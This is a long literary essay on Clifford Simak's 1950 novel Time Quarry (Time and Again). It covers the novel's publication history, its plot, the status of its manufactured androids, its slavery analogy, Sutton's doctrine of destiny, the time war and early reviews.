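# Clifford Simak's Time Quarry (Time and Again) and its war over whether androids are human

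## What is Time Quarry, and what happens in it?

*Time Quarry* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Clifford D. Simak. *Galaxy Science Fiction* serialized it from October to December 1950, and Simon and Schuster published it as a book, *Time and Again*, in 1951. Its hero, Asher Sutton, returns to Earth about the year 7990 after twenty years on a planet that no other human has managed to reach. He plans to write a book about what he learned there. People in the future have read that book and are fighting a war over it, and much of the dispute concerns androids. The novel's androids are people of flesh, made from chemicals in laboratories, who have a mark on the forehead and cannot reproduce biologically. The metal machines that serve humans are called robots.

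### Simak and Galaxy

Simak (1904–1988) came from Millville, in southwestern Wisconsin, and worked for newspapers from 1929 until he retired in 1976, mostly at the *Minneapolis Star*. His first published story, in 1931, dealt with time travel. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D*, time travel became his favourite device for getting aliens into rural Wisconsin. Through the 1940s he wrote steadily for John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. He was 46 when *Time Quarry* appeared. By then he had published more than thirty science fiction stories but only one novel in book form, *Cosmic Engineers*, which had come out a few months earlier.

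*Galaxy* was a new magazine and a new market for Simak. Its first publisher, the Italian company World Editions, had lost a lot of money on another magazine in the United States. Vera Cerutti of World Editions had once edited true-detective magazines with H. L. Gold. She asked him for ideas, and he proposed science fiction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Galaxy Science Fiction*, the magazine paid at least three cents a word from the start, matching the best rates in the field. Campbell's magazine leaned towards technology, and Campbell had recently taken up Dianetics, while Gold preferred psychology, sociology and satire.

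The first issue, dated October 1950, cost 25 cents and opened its fiction with part one of *Time Quarry*, ahead of stories by Theodore Sturgeon, Fritz Leiber and Isaac Asimov. David Stone's cover painting illustrated Simak's serial with a scene on a hunting asteroid.

### Three titles and two endings

In that same issue, Gold's magazine told readers they were getting the whole novel. A notice quoted in SF Magazines' *Galaxy v01n01, October 1950* promised that Simon and Schuster would publish the book the next year "in exactly the same form", apart from minor editing. But the final chapter of *Time and Again* differs from the serial on a plot point, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the 1951 book as a revision with a different ending.

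Dell gave the novel its third title in 1953, when it issued a 25-cent paperback called *First He Died*. The title refers to Sutton, who has died once before the story begins. Ace later reprinted the book as *Time and Again*, and publishers abroad brought out more than a dozen translations between 1952 and 2005. Fantasy Literature's *First He Died by Clifford D. Simak*, an admirer's long review, also records a 2020 reissue by Armchair Fiction with Dell's title and cover painting. Most of these editions are based on the book. Readers who want the magazine's ending can turn to an ebook that Fiction Hunter Press published in 2014 under the original title. FictionDB's *Time Quarry* describes it as the version from *Galaxy*.

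### The world of the year 7990

The opening chapters of *Time and Again* (Simak, 1951) introduce the setting mostly through what two tired men notice and worry about. Humans have spent five thousand years spreading through the galaxy, and Earth is now the capital of an empire. The empire is weak because there are hardly any humans to run it, and other intelligent species hopelessly outnumber them. The authorities therefore treat human life as sacred and respond with terrible vengeance whenever a non-human kills a human, since they believe the race would not last long otherwise.

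A human who kills another human, however, has almost nothing to fear from the courts. Duels are legal and follow a formal code, and revenge is fairly respectable. The shortage of humans also explains why they manufacture androids to help run the empire, though they keep the androids firmly in a lower social position.

Earth has become something like a very large garden. People no longer farm it, and they grow flowers in the soil instead. Public buildings stand miles apart, with parks and houses in between, and the weather service holds back the rain until everyone is asleep. People travel between buildings by teleport booth. A mentophone cap lets them talk mind to mind with someone across the galaxy, and a psych tracer can pick out one person's brain pattern from millions of miles away. People also live a long time, and Adams, the official who appears first, expects to hold his job for another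 hundred years.

### The visitor and the wrecked ship

Christopher Adams is Sutton's superior in the government service that deals with alien worlds. At sunset he sits on his patio thinking about work, though he forbids himself to do so during this hour of the day. On Aldebaran XII, fifty light-years away, a machine is wrapped around a tree on a riverbank, and three humans and two androids are dead. Adams doesn't believe it was an accident, because machines now respond to danger with almost human intelligence and would not run into a tree. He doesn't suspect a human killer either, because a human would have had no reason to hide. He concludes that something else killed the three humans, and that frightens him.

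A stranger crosses the patio, and Adams takes him for a new neighbour. The man says he is Adams's successor in office and has come back from more than a century ahead. Adams knows of only one experiment in time travel. Two weeks earlier a man named Michaelson claimed to have gone one second into the future, and Adams laughed at the report because nobody could measure such a trip or care about it. The stranger replies that Michaelson will manage five seconds on his next attempt, and that everything has to start somewhere. He then tells Adams that Asher Sutton, who has been missing for twenty years and is still on the payroll out of sentiment, will land early in the morning in five days, and that Adams must make sure he dies.

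Sutton lands on schedule in a ship that should not be able to fly, since its motors are dead and its vision port is broken. He has brought it down with his mind, and the last few miles were almost too much for him. Before anyone reaches the door, he has to remind himself to breathe and then to start his heart, because his body ran on some other system during the voyage. He also talks to somebody named Johnny, who answers with a feeling of comfort inside Sutton's brain.

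The explanation emerges slowly over the rest of the novel. Adams's service had sent Sutton to a planet of the star 61 Cygni, eleven light-years away. A kind of screen had kept out every earlier ship. Sutton got through, but crashed and died. The inhabitants, whom Simak calls "symbiotic abstractions", brought him back to life and rebuilt his body and mind. Johnny is one of them. Sutton lived among them for two decades and returned with coded notes for a book on their teaching that a destiny accompanies every living thing.

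The people who meet Sutton in his first hour on Earth know none of this. An android with a faint serial number tattooed on his forehead meets the ship and insists on driving the barefoot, bearded Sutton to "a human", an operations chief called Thomas Davis. Davis asks why the ship carries no identification, and Sutton says that rain washed the paint off. Davis then claims that his father was a friend of Sutton's father. Sutton, whose parents died in a pandemic fifty years ago, asks how his own father is, and Davis assures him that he is very well. Sutton thanks Davis for the tip-off and leaves for his old hotel, the Orion Arms, while Davis hurries to the visaphone. The hotel's android desk clerk has kept Sutton's suite ready for twenty years and remembers how he likes his eggs.

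### The duel, the book and the asteroid

Sutton's enemies soon act against him. A notorious marksman challenges him to a duel for no reason that Sutton can see. Sutton wins, killing the man with a shot in the arm that should not have been fatal. This is one of the first signs of how much the beings in 61 Cygni have altered him. He later finds that he can draw energy from engines and distant stars, move dice without touching them, enter the minds of people and animals, and kill with a thought. He also dies and comes back to life more than once.

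One of the dead in the wreck on Aldebaran XII was holding a book by Asher Sutton, who has not written any book. A second craft, from the future, then crashes on Earth, and Sutton finds another copy on its dying pilot. The book is titled *This Is Destiny*, according to ITTDB's *Time and Again*, an entry in its catalogue of time-travel fiction. Sutton now has the finished text of a book for which he has only notes in his luggage.

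An android also brings him a suitcase that his family's old robot had packed. The suitcase contains a letter that an ancestor wrote in Wisconsin in 1987, about six thousand years earlier. The letter is the first hint that his business on Earth will take him into the past.

Two people seem to be on Sutton's side. Eva Armour keeps turning up when he is in danger, and he cannot make out her motives. Herkimer is an android who belonged to the man Sutton killed in the duel. Sutton trusts neither of them, with some reason, because they more or less kidnap him. They take him for safety to an asteroid he now owns as a result of the duel. According to the summary of the second instalment in Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1950*, both of them press him there to get on with the book.

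By this stage Sutton and the reader can see that the attacks are about the book he will write, which will teach that humans stand no higher than any other form of life, androids included. In the centuries after he writes it, three parties fight over it by sending agents back in time. One wants Sutton dead before he can begin, another wants him to write the book as he intends, and the third, the Revisionists, wants him to write a version that puts humans above all others. In the second instalment, Sutton also dies again, revives, and starts travelling in time to find out more about the book, which everyone else seems to know better than he does.

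### Ten years in Wisconsin

The search takes him to 1977, to Bridgeport, Wisconsin, a few miles from the town where Simak was born, and to an ancestor's farm. He gets stranded there and stays ten years, which would bring him to 1987, the date on the letter in the suitcase.

The novel slows down in these chapters. Sutton looks out over the river country and thinks about how much humans missed by hurrying off to the stars. He also spends the decade training himself in the powers he has discovered, including telepathy, according to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, December 1950*, which covers the third instalment. By the time he leaves Wisconsin, he understands what he can do, which he did not when he stepped barefoot out of the ship.

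### The offer and the choice

After Wisconsin, Sutton meets the leader of the Revisionists. By this point, the story has reached as far forward as the year 8500. The leader offers Sutton enormous rewards to change the book so that humans become the dominant species of the universe, and does not threaten to kill him.

The androids know the offer is serious. They have protected Sutton and waited for his book, but they still cannot tell which side he will choose. If he accepts, the Revisionists will have what they need to subdue the universe, given enough time. If he sides with the androids, he can use his powers against the Revisionists' attacks in the time war. He has also learned that later readers will twist his words into a case for human supremacy, so he has to write the book in a way that nobody can misread.

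Black Gate describes the two alternatives without revealing Sutton's decision. Fantasy Literature reveals that Sutton eventually writes the book and that it changes the course of human and nonhuman history. The two versions of the novel differ in the final chapter, so the serial that concluded in *Galaxy* in December 1950 has a different ending from the Simon and Schuster edition published a year later.

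## What are the novel's androids, and why are they not counted as human?

Simak defines the androids in the second chapter of *Time and Again*. Sutton is looking at the people in a spaceport lobby, and the definition runs through his mind like a dictionary entry. An android is an artificial human, "Human in all but two respects", which are the forehead mark and the inability to reproduce biologically.

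Sutton treats androids as a kind of human when he describes what they are, but as something else when he describes how people treat them. His definition uses the noun "human", yet a few lines earlier he reads the mark as meaning "This man is not a human, although he looks like one." By the end of the passage he is contrasting androids with "real humans" and thinking how firmly those humans keep androids in their place.

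### Whether androids can reproduce

The androids cannot have children, but the later chapters show that they can make new androids. Sharp (2023), who retells the novel at length in a study of Simak's fiction, describes a secret laboratory called the Cradle, where androids make others and leave off the mark. Their numbers can therefore grow without any human's permission. This explains why some plot summaries describe androids as able to reproduce, which appears to contradict the second chapter. The definition still holds as long as it includes the word "biologically."

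In Wisconsin Sutton meets Arnold Dean, a man from the year 8386, who tells him that the androids think they are the equals of humans, then spits on the ground. Like the androids' other enemies, Dean is counting on their inability to reproduce, which he says leaves them no chance. He would have a point if humans controlled all the laboratories, since they could then end the android population by ceasing to make androids. Either Dean doesn't know about the Cradle or he doesn't think it counts.

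### How the empire tells people apart

After twenty years away, Sutton has forgotten that androids exist. He remembers only when the man who meets his ship calls him "sir" and he sees the serial number on the man's forehead. Davis, the operations chief, has the word "(Human)" on his office door, between his name and his job title. The label would be pointless if humans held every office, so androids presumably hold some of them. Androids do skilled work elsewhere in the novel: one runs the desk at Sutton's hotel, another answers Adams's calls, and another practises law.

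Adams distinguishes between humans and androids when he thinks about deaths. Thinking about the wreck on Aldebaran XII, he counts three humans and two androids and concedes that "androids were almost human", but then twice thinks only of "three humans dead". His rule about avenging human deaths presumably covers killings by androids as well as by aliens, but he thinks of no penalty for killing an android. He calls human life "sacrosanct" because it is scarce, and he doesn't appeal to anything that humans can feel or do and androids cannot.

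Androids are also property. The duel that won Sutton his asteroid also won him the android Herkimer, because, according to Sharp, the law gives Sutton a third of the dead Geoffrey Benton's estate, including Herkimer. Sharp says that androids have no rights, though an android lawyer complicates that a little. He comes to Sutton on behalf of Buster, a robot that has been with the Sutton family for four thousand years. Buster has taken out a homestead at the edge of the galaxy and wants to be free, and Sutton agrees. The lawyer's role doesn't show that he is free himself, however, and Buster still needed his owner's consent.

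### Androids and robots

Buster is metal and the lawyer is flesh. Herkimer cares a great deal about that difference. Lying on a bed in the lodge on the asteroid, he reflects that a robot is a machine and a caricature of a Man, whereas he is a Man in every way that matters. (He does make one exception, which is that he feels he has no soul.)

Herkimer's distinction between androids and robots is awkward. Humans make robots and own them, and robots have no children, so most of what people hold against Herkimer applies to them as well. Some robots also seem to have minds of their own. When Sutton asks the robot at an information desk whether he can get out of Benton's challenge, it says he can't and lectures him about a species that has legalized murder and dressed it up as chivalry. Another robot, Buster, wanted freedom enough to send a lawyer. If moral opinions and a wish for liberty count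 in favour of an android, they ought to count for something in a robot. Herkimer can reply that robots are not flesh and blood, but that is an argument about what a body is made of, and humans make a very similar one about him. Sharp remarks that the robots apparently take no part in the war.

### The reasons for excluding androids

The android Herkimer lists the reasons why he is not a Man: he was made in a laboratory, has a tattoo, is owned and cannot have children. Ownership can't explain his low status, because being owned is what that status consists of. The remaining reasons are his manufacture, his sterility and his tattoo. The empire also has its own reason not to count androids as human, since it needs their labour.

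Manufacture looks like the most serious of these. In Sutton's words, an android's mother is "a bin of chemicals" and its father is human technology. People generally own what they make, and no android would exist if humans had not decided to produce one. But being born rather than made does not by itself protect anyone from being owned. Herkimer compares himself to cattle, which people also breed for use, and humans own cattle even though cattle have mothers. Davis is protected because his mother was human. Once the argument depends on having a human mother, manufacture is just another way of saying that androids are not human, which is the point in dispute.

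Sterility is easier to reject as a test. Some humans cannot or do not have children, yet their deaths matter no less under Adams's rule. A defender of the empire could reply that humans reproduce as a group, but androids could claim the same, since the Cradle lets them as a group produce the next generation. Outnumbered humans have a practical reason to prize births, but they make androids to fill that same gap in their numbers. The definition also leaves open whether the makers were unable to make androids fertile or chose not to. If they chose not to, they are denying androids human status because of their own decision.

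The tattooed number on an android's forehead is the weakest evidence that androids are not human. Sutton cannot tell androids from humans until he sees their foreheads, and people would hardly need the tattoo if some natural difference set the two apart. The mark shows whom the empire has classed as androids, but not why. Tattooing Davis's forehead would not change his birth or his abilities.

Labour is another reason androids are not counted as human. In Sharp's account, Adams fears that a new idea could set off a rebellion while humans are stretched so thinly across the galaxy, and he concludes that it would be better to snuff out one man and his idea. He has a real problem as an administrator, and it explains why humans would lose by granting equality, but it has no bearing on whether androids are owed it. Adams may also be wrong about the loss. Sutton later argues that androids should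 fill the human ranks among the stars as equals, which could ease the shortage of people.

### Sutton's argument about inferiority

Sutton explains the prejudice against androids to Trevor, the leader of the Revisionists, when Trevor tries to buy him. In the central passage, which Fantasy Literature quotes, Sutton says humans still need to feel superior to other humans because of "some arbitrary and unimportant difference". He says this difference was once "religion, nationality, the color of the skin" and is now the ability to reproduce.

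When he says "other humans", he means androids. He already considers them human, and he is explaining to Trevor why people deny it. The wish to look down on somebody came first, and people in each age found a difference to justify it. This is a good reason to distrust the latest difference, but it can't show that the difference is unimportant, because people with bad motives are sometimes right about facts. The case of the childless human shows that it is unimportant.

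The other half of the passage is about power. "We gave them inferiority", Sutton says, and by making androids less than human, people gave them the kind of motive to fight that humans lost long ago. Sharp paraphrases inferiority as a gift, since androids still have something to prove and humans don't. This is a shrewd thing to tell Trevor, who admires conviction and wants his species to win. Even if he doesn't care about justice, he can see that his own side is producing determined enemies. But if androids get their drive from being denied equality, they should lose some of it once they become equals. They would then be no better at holding the galaxy than anyone else, so Sutton's case for freeing them can't rest on their usefulness for long.

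He isn't hopeful that humans will agree. In one of the reader-posted passages in Goodreads' *Time and Again Quotes*, he thinks that the human race lacks the humility to "unquestioningly accord equality". But another passage there mentions a human "here and there" who sees that people cannot make themselves special "by mere self-assertion".

### Herkimer

Herkimer first appears as a servant delivering his owner's challenge to Sutton. Since Sutton has no gun, Herkimer hands him a .45. After the duel, Herkimer goes to the winner as property. Sharp reports that Herkimer complains he is not allowed to stand on his own abilities.

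The end of the book reveals how great those abilities are. Herkimer, an android Sutton owns, has been the chief strategist of the androids' campaign to get Sutton's book written. He and Eva Armour have worked for years, with information from the future, to arrange Sutton's life so that he would be ready to write it. Sutton has carried out Herkimer's plan without knowing it, and he still doesn't know when he flies off to Buster's homestead.

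Herkimer and Eva have used Sutton for an end that they kept from him. This is very strong evidence that Herkimer is an agent with purposes of his own, but it also reflects badly on how he treats people, since using people is what he and Eva hold against humans. Dean complains that androids are deceptive and will fight you one day and polish your shoes the next. He may well be right about the behaviour, but a person who is legally owned cannot openly organize against his owner, so the secrecy shows little about android character in general.

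### Eva Armour

A Kirkus Reviews (1951) notice, dated two weeks before the novel's publication, revealed that Eva is an android. It introduced her as Sutton's prospective love and added "(mfd.human)" after her name. The abbreviation stands for "manufactured human", which fairly summarizes the second chapter's definition. Sutton doesn't learn that she comes from the Cradle, though he takes her to dinner, longs for her through his years in Wisconsin and parts from her with difficulty.

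Under the definition, an android differs from a human in having a mark and in not having been born. Eva has no mark, and nobody can tell by looking at her that she wasn't born. She therefore gets all the courtesy and freedom that Herkimer does not, although they have the same kind of origin. Sutton loves her, so his love can't depend on her having been born.

A supporter of the empire would call Eva a counterfeit, like a forged banknote that is accepted until someone checks it. A forged note is worthless because the right bank did not issue it, however good the printing, so the comparison applies to Eva only if people get their worth from whoever produced them. That is the argument from manufacture again, and it is much harder to accept about someone the hero has loved for most of the book.

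### Sutton

Sutton is counted as human even though his body is far from normal. When he lands on Earth, he has only just restarted his heart and lungs. A secret scan in his hotel room reveals two hearts, two circulatory systems and a nervous system that makes no sense to the examiners. Sharp calls him "barely human at all except in outward appearance". An ordinary android's body differs from a human's in a single function, so it is much closer to Davis's body than Sutton's is.

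Yet when Sutton tells Davis "I'm a human", Davis points him to a chair. Sutton later fights a duel under human law, inherits from the loser and becomes Herkimer's owner. Adams comes to think Sutton is dangerous and considers having him killed, but Sutton still isn't anyone's property. Trevor calls him a traitor to humankind, which implies that he belongs to it.

Unlike Herkimer, Sutton had a human birth, and his life continues from it. He remembers his parents and his old hotel, and most people would agree that he is the same man who left, even if beings on another world have rebuilt him. This continuity explains why he is still Asher Sutton, but not why he may own someone like Herkimer.

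Near the end, Sutton lets the androids scan his body and make copies to use as spies. The copies would have different faces but the same two brains and special powers. Under the empire's rules, each copy would be an android because a laboratory made it, and Sutton, as a human, would be entitled to own it.

### Slavery and race

Kirkus Reviews read the novel as being about "an empire built on slavery", and much of it supports that reading. Androids are inherited as part of estates, have numbers on their skin and say "sir". Eva passes as human, much as some light-skinned Black Americans passed as white to escape discrimination. Sutton names prejudice over skin colour as a forerunner of the prejudice against androids. Sharp points out that the book appeared when the civil rights movement was in its early days.

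The comparison with American slavery is imperfect because androids have no past. Slavers took people from their families and countries, and the descendants of those people could remember or imagine the freedom that had been stolen. Sutton sees that androids have no such history. He thinks they are "worse than the disinherited" and calls them "the never-weres". Parenthood also differs. In American slavery a child inherited the mother's condition, so owners grew richer when enslaved women had children. The empire's owners get new androids from laboratories, and they use the androids' lack of children as an excuse for owning them.

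Humans made these people to serve, and this is the hardest difference from human slavery to answer. A slaveholder took away a life that would have gone on without him, while an android's maker can say that the android would not exist if there had been no job for it. But causing someone to exist gives a person duties at least as easily as it gives a claim. Parents have sometimes had children to work on the farm, and few people now think that this entitled them to sell the children.

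The case would be more troubling if the makers had produced people who truly wanted only to serve. They did not manage this with Herkimer, who wants to be an equal. Nobody could tell from the attentive manners of Ferdinand, the clerk at Sutton's hotel, whether he is content to serve or is one of the fighters, because androids in this novel wait on humans by day and fight them by night.

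## What does Sutton's book say, and how is a war fought over it?

Sutton's book, *This Is Destiny*, is based on the one claim he brought home from 61 Cygni, that every living thing has a destiny, whatever its origin. Five centuries later, people are still fighting over what that claim implies.

### Johnny and his people

Simak calls these beings "symbiotic abstractions". In biology, symbiosis is a close association between two different organisms, and an abstraction has no body, so the phrase suggests minds without bodies that live alongside creatures that have them. Sutton brings one home inside his head and calls him Johnny.

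Johnny uses no words in the opening chapters. When Sutton whispers that they have made it home, Simak likens Johnny's response to the comfort of an eight-year-old snuggling into bed, and then to a dog's muzzle against a palm. These homely comparisons make Johnny, a being with a cosmic secret, sound like a companion rather than a master. Later, according to Fantasy Literature, Johnny advises Sutton in difficult situations.

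### What Simak means by destiny

Destiny, as Sutton means it, is closer to guidance than to fate, to judge by Johnny, who comforts and advises him but leaves him to act. Sutton can't mean an outcome that nobody can avoid. If every outcome were fixed, nobody could gain by killing him, and Trevor, the leader of the Revisionists, would have no reason to offer him a bribe. Having a destiny doesn't let Sutton foresee what will happen either. He is bewildered for the first half of the novel and thinks early on that "none of it makes sense."

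Simak believed in something similar outside his fiction. In a 1978 interview, excerpted on the Wikiquote page *Clifford D. Simak*, he said that by the purpose of life he meant the purpose of all life on Earth and any life on other planets. The idea also appears in his later novel *A Choice of Gods*. *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak* (Sharp, 2023) recounts how an old man in that novel, who has watched the seasons for many centuries, decides that a single plan must govern everything from the electron to the rim of the universe. Sutton's doctrine is more personal, because in it each creature has its own destiny. An owner who controls an android's whole life may therefore be keeping that android from following its destiny.

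This may be why the meaning of "destiny" can seem to shift. wmconnolley (2024), a blogger who found the novel's musings muddled, thought the point was that the book might somehow help the androids "seize control of their own destiny, or something." In that phrase destiny means self-government rather than a companion in the mind, but the two are connected, because an android who learns that he has a destiny has a new reason to demand the freedom to follow it.

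### From destiny to equality

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Every living thing has a destiny, whatever its origin.
2. Androids are living things.
3. Androids therefore have destinies, just as humans do.
4. Humans would have a special title to rule only if they had a destiny that other living things lacked.
5. Humans therefore have no special title to rule androids or any other form of life.

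Probably nobody in the novel would dispute that androids are alive. Simak's own definition of them mentions "the strange reaction that is known as life." The argument applies whether that reaction began in a womb or a laboratory, so it refutes the claim that androids are inferior because they were manufactured.

In the same interview, Simak gave another argument for the kinship of living things. He said that people could in principle trace their ancestry back to the first blob of living material, and could do the same for a spider, the grass and a toad, so "We are all genetic brothers". This argument has the advantage that biologists can find evidence for common descent, but it excludes androids, which have no ancestors, and creatures from other stars, which don't belong to Earth's family tree. Destiny can include both because it doesn't depend on descent.

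The weakest step in the argument concerns what would entitle humans to rule. A supremacist could justify human rule without appealing to destiny, by saying that humans rule because they are able to or, as Adams more or less believes, because there are so few of them that they would die out otherwise. Sutton's doctrine refutes only the belief that the universe has chosen humans. That still matters in an empire whose rulers want to feel chosen, but it doesn't address Adams's reason for human rule.

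The argument also covers too much. Grass is alive, so it has a destiny too, but hardly anyone would conclude that mowing a lawn is wrong in the way that owning Herkimer is. To get from the equality of all life to freedom for androids, Sutton has to add facts about androids, for example that they make plans and resent being owned. Those facts support freeing them whether or not they have destinies.

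Robots are a harder case. Simak's definition of life includes androids, but he offers nothing comparable for robots, which are metal. If robots are not alive, the doctrine excludes them, and Buster, the family robot who asked Sutton for his freedom, has no destiny to follow. Sutton would then have replaced a test based on birth with one based on chemistry. If robots are alive, he needs an account of life that doesn't depend on chemicals, and the argument doesn't contain one. Simak took up robots and destiny again in a 1960 story, "All the Traps of Earth". Its robot hero has gained a paranormal power and wonders whether humans will now acquire it through him, and whether this was the prime purpose of robots all along. He calls this "the working out of human destiny" and seems not to consider that the destiny might be his own.

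### A revelation nobody can check

Sutton is the only witness for the claim that every living thing has a destiny. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, October 1950*, unexplained anomalies keep every other ship away from the planet he visited, so nobody else can question its inhabitants. His strange body is good evidence that something happened to him there, and a ship that flies without motors is even better evidence, but neither shows that what the inhabitants told him is true.

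A worse problem is that these beings rebuilt Sutton's mind as well as his body, so they could also have made him certain that they were right, and he would have no way of telling. Johnny's comforting presence can't settle the matter, since a deceiver could be comforting too. The novel gives readers good reason to like Johnny, but a sceptic on Earth would need some other reason to believe him.

So the case for the androids is safer without the doctrine. Sutton tells Trevor that people have always found some unimportant difference to look down on, and that point doesn't depend on anything he learned at 61 Cygni. The doctrine adds hope, especially for androids such as Herkimer, who feels he has no soul. Sutton seems to expect this. In his first hour back on Earth, before he has met any of the people who will fight over him, he looks at the androids in the lobby and thinks, "These are the ones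 who will listen to me." He also expects them to protect him if humans turn against him.

### The sides in the war

Reviewers count the sides differently. Black Gate describes a contest between the androids and the Revisionists. The reviewer wmconnolley treats the "Bad People" as a single group who want either to stop the book or to bowdlerise it, and Fantasy Literature counts three alliances. Three is the better count, because the people who want Sutton dead and the people who want to hire him cannot both succeed.

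Adams's successor speaks for those who want Sutton dead. According to ITTDB's plot summary, he believes Sutton's death would stop a war fought across time. He isn't an obvious champion of human supremacy. When Adams says that humans have conquered the galaxy, the successor tells him that "conquer" is the wrong word. Adams himself fears a rebellion if the book's idea gets out. Both men therefore have reason to want the book never to exist.

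The Revisionists want Sutton to write a book in which destiny favours humans. They might need to change very little. If he wrote that every human has a destiny, and left out the rest of life, they would gain nearly all of his authority. Trevor describes the method frankly in chapter 42, which *Clifford D. Simak* also excerpts. He accepts the word propaganda but prefers to call it psychology, and explains that if you say a thing often enough and well enough, everyone comes to believe it, including you. When Sutton objects that the revised book would not be true, Trevor replies that truth "doesn't have a thing to do with it."

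Trevor's case is stronger than his cynicism makes it sound. Humans are outnumbered everywhere, and a small people may well stay more united if they think they are chosen. A false belief can do that as well as a true one. But if truth didn't matter, Trevor could write the book himself. He needs Sutton because readers care whether the book is true and will trust a man who has been to 61 Cygni.

The androids want Sutton to write what he means. Some humans agree, and aliens would also gain from the book, since it denies that humans have a right to rule any form of life.

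### How the time war works

The war depends on time travel, which humans had to invent for themselves. Adams says that in five thousand years of moving through the galaxy, they have never met a species that could do it. Time travel begins with Michaelson's one-second trip, and Adams's successor, who takes over much more than a century later, can cross that whole interval. By the later years of the war, time machines are ordinary equipment. Simak doesn't explain how their engines work, and Fantasy Literature says his characters take the machines for granted, as people do a kitchen sink.

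The successor's visit shows how an agent can use such a machine without violence. When Adams objects that Sutton's return hasn't happened yet, the successor answers, "In my time it has." His claim sounds mad, but he has named the day, so Adams can test it by waiting. Sutton can offer no such test for his own message. Adams also has an office and a staff, so a traveller with one correct date might turn a whole government service against Sutton.

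In principle the fighting could spread to any date. Simak imagines attacks on the silver mines of Athens, the chariots of Thutmosis III and the sailing of Columbus, in times when people would not even know there was a war. Nobody could defend all of history. In chapter 25 a character compares the problem to three-dimensional chess with a million pieces, a million billion squares and rules that change at every move.

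An attack on Columbus, however, would be reckless. It might change who was born over the next six thousand years, and the attackers could easily erase themselves or their own side. Sutton's book is a much smaller target. It has one author, he writes it at a known time, and the quarrel begins with it. If the Revisionists reach Sutton before publication, they have to persuade only him instead of every reader.

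The same fact makes killing Sutton and revising his book rival strategies, because he can't write Trevor's version if he is dead. The Revisionists therefore need him alive at least until he finishes, and on that point they have more in common with the androids than with Adams's successor. But if the Revisionists win, the successor gets what he came to prevent, a famous book that people will fight over. Sutton's habit of coming back to life also makes bribing him look more practical than shooting him.

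The war over Sutton's book requires a past that people can visit and change. Simak's *City*, published as a book a year after *Time and Again*, has no such past. A character named Joshua explains that if you travel back along the line of time, you find another world instead. A time war would be pointless there because the attackers would be damaging somebody else's history.

The killers' plan in *Time and Again* has a flaw. If Adams kills Sutton before he writes the book, there is no war, and Adams's successor has no reason to come back and ask for the killing. This is hard to resolve unless travellers somehow survive the loss of the future they came from, though Fantasy Literature credits Simak with nicely resolving the tangles of time travel.

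### Who wrote the book?

The copy of *This Is Destiny* that Sutton takes from the dying pilot is part of a causal loop. Sutton writes the book, printers reproduce it for centuries, and somebody carries a copy into the past, where Sutton finds it before he has started writing. Having the copy helps convince him that the book matters, so he goes on to write it.

If Sutton simply copied out the text, nobody would ever have composed it, because he would be taking the words from a book he wrote by copying them. Simak avoids this by giving Sutton notes from his twenty years in 61 Cygni. They were in his luggage before the pilot crashed, so the teaching has a source outside the loop. wmconnolley describes him as "half knowing" what the book will contain, so he still has to find the words. The copy can still influence him, since a writer who knows that his book will be important may write it differently.

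wmconnolley has a sharper question. If the ideas are good and already known, anyone could write them down, so why must it be Sutton? He complains that Simak never discusses this and treats Sutton as a prophet with a "holy tract." The androids of the future could indeed print their own copies in 7990 and save everyone a great deal of trouble. The best answer is that the book is testimony. Anybody can repeat an argument for equality, but only Sutton can say that he went to 61 Cygni and learned this there, and a text that he disowned would be worth little. That explains why he must stand behind the book. It doesn't quite explain why he must compose it, and on that point the complaint is fair.

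### Whether Sutton chooses

Finding the copy doesn't force Sutton to write the book. The war makes sense only if people can change what happened, and in that case the copy comes from one possible future, which he can still prevent. Even if the future were fixed, the book would say what it does because he decided to write it that way, since knowing about a decision in advance doesn't cause it.

The androids' secret help is more troubling. A reader can reasonably complain that Herkimer and Eva Armour are nudging Sutton into the part their faction needs him to play, and that this isn't destiny. On Sutton's first morning back, the android clerk at his hotel tells him, "We've been wondering when you would show up." The remark may be simple courtesy, but it sounds suspicious once the reader knows what the androids have been doing.

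Simak answers this in two ways. When Sutton arrives on Earth, he already has the teaching and thinks of androids as his audience, so Herkimer and Eva didn't give him his message. And when Trevor makes his offer, the androids don't know what Sutton will say. They have prepared him to write, but he could still write for the other side.

This preserves the choice itself but doesn't excuse the secrecy. Johnny also guides Sutton from outside, but Sutton knows Johnny is there and can argue with him, which he can't do with a plan nobody has told him about.

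### A text that nobody can twist

Sutton decides to write the book so plainly that later readers cannot turn it into a case for human supremacy. An earlier scene suggests that plain writing won't be enough. In chapter 5, Sutton tries to get out of his duel by telling a robot that he supposes he is a Christian and citing the commandment against killing. The robot says the commandment doesn't count. When Sutton protests that it is "clear and specific," the robot agrees but says that humans discredited it by never obeying it, and that they can't forget a law one moment and invoke it the next.

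People found ways around "Thou shalt not kill" without changing a word, and no sentence in *This Is Destiny* could be much plainer than that. Unlike most scripture writers, Sutton has learned from the future how readers will misuse his book, so he can say outright that androids are included and close any loopholes the Revisionists have used. They will then look for others. Some of them have no reason to read him correctly, and one character in chapter 24 cheerfully calls himself a propagandist who needn't know what he is talking about as long as he is convincing.

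Even Sutton's hopes for humanity would give the Revisionists something to use. The few humans in chapter 39 who side with the androids see that it would be to Man's greater glory to live as one form of life among others, one that could "lead and teach and be a friend" rather than conquer and rule. This idea is generous, but it still puts humans ahead of other life. If Sutton used those words in his book, a Revisionist could support his case by quoting just the word "lead."

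## How has the novel been judged, and where does it stand among stories of artificial people?

Most reviewers have liked *Time and Again* for its inventiveness and its sympathy with the androids. The most common complaint is about the plot. One reader thinks Simak worries about the androids for no reason, while another thinks he hardly worries about them at all.

### The first reviews

Kirkus Reviews ran a four-sentence notice on 1 March 1951. It opens with a joke about paging Einstein and closes with praise for "Superior supersonic effects." In between, the reviewer credits Eva Armour with strengthening Sutton's suspicion that Earth "cannot exploit an empire built on slavery," which might mean that Earth has no right to do it, or only that the arrangement won't last. The reviewer included slavery in this short notice but left out the duel, the asteroid and Sutton's book.

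Groff Conklin reviewed the novel for *Galaxy* in August 1951. A 1983 Ace paperback quotes him on the novel's complexity and enormous inventiveness, and the "real, honest, practical ethical thinking" behind it. He also called it "an idea book."

This praise deserves some skepticism, because Conklin reviewed for *Galaxy*, which had serialized the novel the previous autumn. The cover quotation also has an ellipsis in the middle, and the publisher would have left out any reservations. Still, Conklin mentioned the novel's ethics as well as its inventiveness, which he didn't have to do just to please his editor. Open Road Media, which now publishes the novel, has cut the quotation to "Enormously inventive."

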